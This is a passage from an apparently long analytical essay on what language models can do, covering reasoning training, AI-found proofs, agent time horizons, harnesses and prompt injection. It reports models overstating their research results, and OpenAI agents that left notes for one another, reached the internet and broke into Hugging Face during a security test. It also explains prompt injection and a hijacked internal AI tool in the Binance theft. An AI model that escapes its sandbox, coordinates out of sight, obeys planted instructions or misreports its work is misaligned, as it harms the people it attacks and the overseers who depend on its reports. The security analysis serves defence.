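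Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar boundary. They trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted a solution only if every step was correct. On stories of that length, RLVR improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Applying it to stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on the harder stories. Training on stories of 17 to 20 operations, which were almost always too hard, did not bring the same gains.

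Combining familiar steps in new ways is very different from coming up with new ideas. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, using arrangements of the calculation that were not in their training. In *OMEGA* (2025), RLVR raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But it usually added little when a problem combined two trained skills, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy.

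Creating an ability is also harder to distinguish from making one more reliable when tasks are long, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a "multiplicative barrier". If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but to a user, it can now do something it couldn't do before. Competence, in the sense of doing a task reliably, has increased whichever side is right about where the steps came from.

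The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about how much RLVR contributes to the strongest models of late 2026. But they do make it difficult to use Yue and colleagues' findings to show that language models can't reason. If RLVR adds nothing new, the base model could already write correct solutions to competition problems, and it learned to do that mainly by predicting text. If RLVR does add something, the finished model is more than a predictor of text. A sceptic who denies one of these conclusions will find it hard to deny the other.

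### What written reasoning adds

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the model can write at length before giving it. Current models write out a chain of reasoning first, and Millière and Buckner report that this lets them solve problems that a network can't solve in a single pass.

In a single pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a network with 16 layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce a token. Thirty of Qu's operations in a row would probably be too many. But if the network writes down the string after each operation, each new string takes only one easy step. Each layer can also use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but in a standard transformer only a written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Producing one token at a time therefore makes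 a longer calculation possible. The model that Bangera and Gupta studied has 16 layers and writes about 180 tokens per problem, so its calculation can run through as many as 2,880 layers in sequence.

Salvaggio writes that the model's language "does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning". This is partly right, since the written steps feed into what the network computes next. But the network also computes a lot that it never writes down, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" before it began the line.

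The written steps may also be wrong or irrelevant. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a chain can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or even nonsensical chains. The reward helps to explain this. If only the answer is checked, faulty working that reaches the correct answer earns the same reward as a sound proof, and training makes both more likely. Yue and colleagues looked at six very hard competition problems that their RLVR-trained model had answered correctly, and found fully correct working for only four. Zhang and colleagues found that checking the steps as well improved the reasoning, but they could do this because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step.

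When Bangera and Gupta corrupted an early step in the model's reasoning and let it continue, it still reached the right answer in some 170 cases. The model may have corrected the mistake, or its answer may never have depended on that step. Reading the chain of thought won't always show which happened. To find out, researchers have to change the written step in a predictable way, as they do with activations, and see whether the answer changes with it.

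## What current models can do and where they still fail

The experiments on rewards used small models, so they are poor evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders can't inspect those models, but they can compare what the models do with what "it just generates tokens" led people to expect. People who take the phrase to mean that a model blends pieces of remembered text have expected models to produce no original results, collapse on long tasks, and fail when someone alters a familiar problem.

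### Original results

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine called the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

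In August OpenAI followed with solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that each had cost less than $2,000 to solve, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the company "did try other major problems without success".

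In October OpenAI published results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns maps of cities joined by roads, where each city is given a colour from a palette. Each road has its own rule, under which the colour of the city at one end fixes the colour of the city at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one city, following the roads, and starting again with another colour if two rules clash. Among maps where no colouring obeys every rule, some have a colouring that obeys 99% of the rules, while others have none that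 obeys more than 1%. Khot conjectured that, with a large enough palette, telling these two kinds of map apart is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing it would also solve a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. He conjectured that the same is true however close the two percentages are to 100 and 0.

The conjecture matters because many other problems depend on it. Suppose you want to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says it has similar consequences for a range of optimisation problems.

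OpenAI's proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the theorem's statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. About 42% of the October results had a complete certificate. OpenAI withdrew three proofs from the collection within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. In November, after many more results, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

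A proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis prompted that post. Levent Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The original hypothesis, from 1859, says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. This is equivalent to a limit on how far the number of primes up to n can stray from a simple estimate. AI had already proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line, and Aaronson says that result has most of the same consequences for number theory.

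People chose the problems, and their earlier work was in the training text, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that a mathematician guided the model step by step. Mowshowitz wrote in October that most of the 4,000 problems came with a single prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to say how much advice the other prompts contained. But each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues take to rule out the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

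Many proofs by people recombine known methods, so saying the same of the models' proofs is a strong objection only if the models stay close to what they have read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's paper on the night it came out. Earlier attempts had relied on certain codes, which spread information out so that a few spot checks reveal errors. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the proof used neither of the familiar codes and called its construction "completely new" and bizarre.

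She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. It cites irrelevant work and uses earlier results without explaining why known impossibility theorems don't rule them out. Someone who thinks language models are fluent but empty would have expected the opposite, a well-written paper without a proof.

The usual reasons for doubting that a good performance reflects competence don't apply here. The model can't have memorised the answers, because nobody had written them down. Nor can it have been right for the wrong reasons, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a false step. In The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that did have this second problem. It was good at spotting malignant skin lesions, but it had partly learned to look for a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included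 one.

The proofs don't settle how reliable the models are. No mathematician could match a model that fully solves 6% of famous open problems, but its solutions would be much less useful if its makers couldn't tell which 6% it had solved. Anyone who thought of these models as parrots expected far too little of them in mathematics, but their success so far doesn't justify believing the next proof without checking it.

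### Long tasks

Yann LeCun's argument about accumulating errors seems to show that no system of this kind could finish a long proof. If each token has a probability e of taking the text off course, a text of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being an error, the chance of producing 5,000 tokens without an error is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. At the same error rate, the chance of producing even 1 million tokens without an error is less than one in 10^434.

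The arithmetic is right, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The formula assumes that every error is fatal, but a model can detect a mistake, for example when its code crashes, and fix it. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors drops to 0.01% per token, and the chance of success over 5,000 tokens rises from 0.7% to 61%. If it repairs 99%, the chance is 95%.

A model can also learn to recover from mistakes. The network trained only on efficient taxi routes got lost after a few forced detours, while the one trained on random routes was barely affected. Text that people have polished for publication resembles the efficient routes because it contains few mistakes. In training on rewards, the model instead works from its own attempts, including the mistakes, and gets credit if it still reaches the right answer. LeCun's argument therefore applies better to base models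 than to the models that companies now sell.

The formula also assumes that errors occur at random and independently of one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, provides evidence against this. An agent running on GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt were a coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on about 1.6% of tasks and fail all six times on another 1.6%. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. The outcome therefore depended mostly on the task and only a little on bad luck during the attempt.

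METR made these measurements to estimate time horizons, which it calculates as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts the same tasks, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

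The curve has the form p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours refers to the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If LeCun's formula were a law about language models, this could have happened only if the rate of uncorrected errors had fallen just as dramatically. Perhaps it did, and the formula gives no reason to think that it can't.

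The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's older tasks became too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours was quite close to the January guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

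Some independent analyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short.

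Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This counts against the compounding argument. If errors were independent, an agent that succeeded on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks. The finding also makes the chart harder to interpret, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

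People who expected language models to fail on long tasks were wrong about the kind of tasks METR sets. These are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions a newcomer could follow and results a program can score. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of having software score it.

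### Altered problems

Memorisation can raise a model's test score. In an example from Mitchell's essay, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Exams written for people have a related weakness. They are designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet, so a pass doesn't predict the same abilities in a model as in a law student.

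The problem about the undersized kiwis tests for this by changing a question in a way that shouldn't matter. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, instead uses puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs, one at a time, from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023.

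"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models that write out their reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Beyond a certain number of discs, their accuracy fell to zero. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

Critics soon objected to the scoring. Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of Apple's other puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, yet the models were marked as failing them. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767 moves for a tower of 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, and they wrote correct programs.

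The second objection depends on what the puzzle is supposed to test. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping on each move will complete a ten-disc tower 36% of the time and a 15-disc tower almost never, however well they understand the puzzle. A failure to list the moves is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know how to solve the puzzle, and better evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't carry out a long procedure without slipping. The results from the prompt containing the method suggest the same thing. This would be a real failing for someone who wants a list of moves, but a program is a better way to get the puzzle solved.

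In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. This failure is harder to dismiss than the others because the number of moves can't explain it. The researchers suspected that the tower is common in training text and that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare. If so, the result fits the view that models rely on familiar examples.

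All of these models are now old. Their failures show what language models could get wrong in 2025, but they do not establish the limits of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The Unique Games proof does not show that such failures have gone either, because the kiwi problem showed that a system can do harder things and still fail at easier ones.

Newer tests rely less on small alterations and more on material that the model can't have practised. Epoch AI, a research group, has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times to see whether they get better. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially. Improving with practice is close to what François Chollet means by intelligence, which is how efficiently a learner acquires a new skill, and earlier models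 had done poorly at it. But the test covers only one game, and getting better at it over ten plays requires far less than learning a job.

### Uneven ability

An AI system may do superbly on one problem and then fail on another that looks to us much the same, a pattern Mitchell calls "jagged intelligence". We can safely assume that a person who is good at advanced mathematics can do school arithmetic, because human skills tend to come together, but we can't assume this of AI systems. Mitchell traces the difference to how language models learn. A model starts by predicting text that others have written, while people seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences.

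That may explain part of it, but the results of late 2026 suggest a second cause. Models have improved fastest where a program can check the answer, because companies can then reward correct answers during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, makes this connection and describes two of METR's new tests that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The gap is closing, since METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

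Models got an arithmetic problem about kiwis wrong even though a computer can check the answer instantly, so the lack of an automatic checker can't explain every failure either.

Agents' performance is also uneven in software development, the field where they have had the most practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports some of the figures. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

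Horizons of 27 hours would lead a reader to expect much more than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) measures the gap at a stricter standard of 80% success. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents managed in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong. A more charitable reading is that they are right about the tasks METR uses but people have applied them to other work, which METR itself warns against. METR's horizons compare an agent with a newcomer, because its human testers start without an employee's knowledge of the project, the colleagues and what went wrong last time.

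Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them as they would judge a colleague. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard expected of an employee. Meeting 65% of the requirements is a lot for a text predictor, but the work may still be useless to an employer if the unmet requirements include getting the numbers right.

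### An attempt at original research

The mathematical results suggest that models might do original work in other fields, and Epoch AI tested this for AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced the technique. They were asked to invent a training method that produced as large an improvement, and they could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

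GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain that the human method produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method. They already knew about the technique, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have thought of it themselves.

This comparison is demanding because the human method worked well enough to publish, out of all the ideas researchers were trying at the time. Most human teams given the same budget might not have matched it either. The comparison also covers only one technique. OpenAI's mathematical model fully solved only about 6% of the open problems it tried, so it would most likely have failed if tested on a single problem chosen in advance. Epoch's result shows that models that can prove famous theorems can still fail to do original machine learning research on demand, but it doesn't show that they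 are incapable of such research.

The models also overstated what they had achieved. Owen and Bye answer the question in their article's title with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Someone who remembered that the system generates plausible text would have been better prepared for this than someone who thought of it as a brilliant colleague, because a report of success is easy to write whether or not the experiment worked. In mathematics, Lean rejects a bad proof however confident the paper sounds. Someone has to check a claim about a new training method against the measurements, and for a research plan or a philosophical argument there may be no measurements. People who have watched models prove theorems are now most likely to expect too much of them in work of this kind.

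## How generated text becomes action

The best agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, yet the language model inside them produces only text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. Suppose an online shop's program for calculating each product's average rating crashes whenever a product has no reviews, and the owner asks an agent to fix it.

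### One repair, round by round

The harness first creates a document containing general instructions from the agent's makers, the commands the model may use, the format for writing them, and the owner's request. The model continues the document one token at a time until it has written a command. The harness recognises the format, runs the command and adds the result to the end of the document. Then it passes the whole document back to the model, which continues from there.

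| Round | What the model writes | What the harness does | Text added to the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to run the program's tests | Runs them | One test failed: division by zero on line 12 |
| 2 | A command to show the file | Opens it | The text of the program |
| 3 | A new line 12 that gives "no rating" if there are no reviews | Saves the change | A confirmation |
| 4 | The command to run the tests again | Runs them | All tests passed |
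| 5 | A message explaining the fault | Finds no command, shows the message to the owner and stops | Nothing |

The model's weights stayed the same from the first round to the last, and only the text it had to continue changed. In round 1 it had no way to write the right replacement line, because the document contained neither the error message nor the program.

When a harness runs whatever the model writes, the probability of a piece of text is also the probability of an action. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to a command that deletes a file, and the software samples from the model's probabilities, about one run in a hundred will delete the file. Lin points out more generally that next-token prediction inside such a loop can implement a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

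Lin also separates three kinds of memory, all present in this example. The weights hold the general knowledge that dividing by zero makes a program crash. The document holds the error message. The shop's computer holds the repaired file, which will remain after the document is gone. On a long job, an agent can save notes in a file and reread them when the early rounds no longer fit in the amount of text the model can take in.

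### Newport's argument about the model alone

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport tried to calm his readers. He wrote that a language model on its own "cannot break into anything: all it does is generate reasonable next tokens". Breaking in takes a harness, a program that prompts the model for a plan and for the code for particular steps, then carries out those steps. He concluded that no AI had gone rogue and that people outside cybersecurity had little to worry about personally.

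He is right about the model by itself. If a model writes a correct command to delete a file, the file remains until another program runs the command.

But a harness can't break into anything on its own either. Without a model, the harness in the shop example would assemble its document and wait. It contains no knowledge of ratings or division, and a basic version takes only a few dozen lines of code. With a weak model such as GPT-2, it would seldom receive a usable command, and the program would stay broken. It is therefore misleading to say only that the model can't do the job alone, since the harness can't either.

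Newport's own account also attributes most of the planning to the model. He writes that the model "came up with a quirky (but rational) plan" and that the harness "dutifully attempted to execute" it. He also quotes a finding from ExploitGym, the set of security exercises that OpenAI was using, that agents often succeeded through a different weakness from the one the exercise had pointed out. Newport takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable. They are, but unpredictability alone doesn't explain the agents' success, because a plan that is merely unpredictable will usually fail.

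A harness can contribute to planning by telling the model to write a plan before acting, dividing a job among several copies of the model, or sending the model back to its plan after a failure. These instructions would suit almost any job, though, and they don't specify which line of the program to repair. The harness also carries the plan from one round to the next, because the model keeps no record of its own between rounds. Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose "rabbit" without writing it down because it needed the word only one line later, but a plan that has to last for hours needs to be written in the document or in a file.

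Even if the harness did all the planning, the system as a whole would be just as capable. A chess player who gives her moves by phone never touches a piece, but she can still win. Newport's argument would be reassuring if models and harnesses were hard to combine, but AI companies sell them together, and he says himself that those companies have worked relentlessly on harnesses for programming. The tools that let an agent repair software also help it attack software.

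His argument does support his practical conclusion that the people who run an agent can limit what it does by limiting the harness, since the harness carries out the actions. He blames OpenAI for being careless about this. Limiting the harness is good advice for a company testing its own agents, but it offers less protection against an attacker, who can write a harness without the limits.

### Who gets the credit

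Lin writes that when a model gains access to tools, "the predictor is unchanged; the system is not." One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connects Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to the public databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions called GeneTuring, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A model that can't name the chromosome a gene is on unaided can still write a correct database query that retrieves the answer.

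The lower figures come from several models, so some of the gap may reflect which model each system used. Another of Lin's examples uses only GPT-4. Its accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose by between 32.6% and 49.0% when software looked up relevant text and added it to the prompt.

Adding a part to a system doesn't always improve it. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so it also did better than the doctors who could consult it. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the AI assess each one separately before the AI combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was between 82% and 85%, compared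 with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

People who are impressed by an agent can make the opposite mistake to Newport's and credit the model with what the rest of the system supplies. Suppose each attempt a model makes at a repair has an independent 30% chance of being right. If the harness has perfect tests and allows up to ten attempts, the agent will succeed 97% of the time. Someone who saw only the finished repairs would think the model almost never made a mistake. The same model would be wrong 70% of the time on a program without tests.

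The tests also have to be good. If the shop's tests check only that the program doesn't crash, a repair that rates every unreviewed product 0 will pass, and new products will sink to the bottom of the list.

One of Lin's examples from mathematics is AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions and an automatic evaluator scores them. Across 67 problems, it rediscovered the best known solution to most and improved on the best known solution to several others. Lin argues that the novelty in such cases comes from the search and the evaluator as well as from the model. That seems right, as long as the model is also credited. A checker can only select from what it receives, and a program that typed random symbols would never produce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Lean would accept.

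Sometimes a person chooses which outputs others see. For an exhibition, Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with DALL·E, an OpenAI image generator, and showed about 20 of them. Visitors who judged DALL·E by those pictures would also have been judging Miller's choices. The same is true of readers who judge a chatbot by a striking answer that someone chose to post online.

### Instructions and data in the same stream

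So far, the token description has mostly led people to expect too little of agents. In computer security, it also supports a warning that people who think of an agent as a clever colleague could easily miss. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave this warning in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a box on a website, and the database runs part of it as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because programmers found a complete remedy, which is to send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database always treats the text as data.

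A language model has no such separation. The harness builds one sequence of tokens from its developers' instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the marks are tokens too. As David C puts it, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In one of his examples, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, the candidate has instructed a system they were never supposed to control, which is called prompt injection.

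The shop's agent is open to the same trick. If the owner asks it to summarise customer reviews, one of the reviews could contain an instruction to issue a refund. But the agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because some are useful. Programmers often leave notes explaining how to run a program's tests, and a good agent follows them.

Othello-GPT learned to tell the two players' discs apart although nobody had labelled them, and post-training can similarly teach a model to give the user's request more weight than a sentence in a review. David C therefore goes slightly too far in writing that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. But training can't guarantee that the model will always favour the user's request. A model that ignored 99% of planted instructions would be safe enough if they turned up only by accident. An attacker who made 300 independent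 attempts, however, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers also learn from their failures.

For this reason David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. Filters that block suspicious phrases are a weak defence, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He recommends ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model writes. One rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. So while the shop's agent is reading reviews, it should be able to do only what a customer could. If the remaining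 risk is too high, David C says, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

The warning would hold even for a model that understood every word, because instructions and information both enter the model as text. People also receive both through the same eyes and ears, which is why confidence tricks work on intelligent people.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention AI, but a fuller report on 3 November did. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's findings.

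The attack took five months. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers knew what he did and whom he worked with. In September they infected another engineer's computer through a coding test for a fake job. On 20 October they used that computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

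Press accounts call the AI tool "hijacked" but don't explain how the attackers used it. They may have planted text for it to read, which would be prompt injection, or simply given it requests from the infected computer, as the engineer could have done. In the second case, even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not have helped, because the requests would have arrived through the channel meant for instructions. Strict limits on which systems the tool could reach would have helped either way. If it could reach machines that the engineer couldn't, it was a confused deputy in the traditional sense, whether or not the model was misled.

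AI's part in this hack is easy to overstate. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the practice of letting AI write software. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered program, but an advertisement for any other popular tool could have fooled him. The attack on the second engineer relied on an old-fashioned deception. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal reviews the other steps and concludes that "none of it required a model".

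Segal thinks the attack was new because the victim had AI, whether or not the attacker did. He says that since 2023 most security experts have asked what attackers can do with AI models, and few have asked what attackers can do with the AI tools their targets already use. The token description may encourage that oversight, because a company that thinks its internal assistant just generates text has little reason to list it among the systems that can reach a wallet developer's computer.

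## Goals and intent in the Hugging Face break-in

In the Binance theft, people chose the target. Three months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Some commentators said that the agents had gone rogue. Others replied that a text generator can't intend anything, so attention should be on OpenAI's carelessness. The two groups often meant different things by "intent".

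### Three things people call intent

In the weakest sense, a system has intent if its behaviour persists towards an end. The psychologist William James illustrated this in 1890 with iron filings and Romeo. Filings drawn towards a magnet press against a card held in the way and stay there, whereas Romeo looks for a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet. The agent that repaired the online shop's ratings program would resemble Romeo if its first repair had failed and it had tried another.

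In a stronger sense, something inside the system must also represent the goal and guide what the system does. The word "rabbit" played this role when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet. When researchers replaced "rabbit", the model wrote a different line. An agent's written plan, in the document that the model rereads at every step, can also represent the goal in this way if changing the plan would change the agent's actions.

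The third sense is conscious purpose, where the system is aware of what it is trying to do and wants it as a person would. A system can have the weaker kinds of intent without this one. A guided missile records an aircraft's position and follows the aircraft when it turns, but nobody thinks the missile feels any desire to hit it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about what a system believes and wants without first deciding whether it is conscious. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he argued that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. His example is a chess-playing computer, whose opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of the circuits or from the program, but would never finish in time. The opponent does much better by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the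 pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett later called this strategy the intentional stance. Someone using it works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has come across, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally.

The stance is easy to overuse. Ascribing beliefs and desires is worthwhile only when it leads to correct predictions that a simpler description would miss. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground, for example, adds no predictions to those we already get from gravity.

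Philosophers disagree about what it shows when the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well. Dennett came to hold that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore describe and question a related view, that beliefs strictly don't exist but we can't do without talking about them. Fodor himself held that beliefs are real internal states that cause behaviour. If so, two systems could behave identically while only one had beliefs, and Blockhead, with its database of conversations, would be the one without them.

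The same dispute extends to language models. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that models are more like agents than tools because they can learn from feedback and change their approach to a task. It also argues that the stance is practically indispensable for judging them by their behaviour. Patrick Butlin's condition for desires, a coherent set of learned goals, is harder to meet. A model that tries to fix a bug in one conversation and find a rhyme in the next may have no lasting goals. But someone trying to predict what an agent will do this week can often leave that question open.

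### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Newport says there are 869 exercises, but *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, lists 898, as does OpenAI. An agent succeeds only if it submits the right flag and a second AI, acting as a judge, reads the record of the attempt and confirms that the agent used the intended weakness.

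Some exercises may be impossible to solve that way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI still ran tens of thousands of agents on the exercises, some for days, and switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but that isn't what happened, as the table shows.

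| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, and in some cases reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
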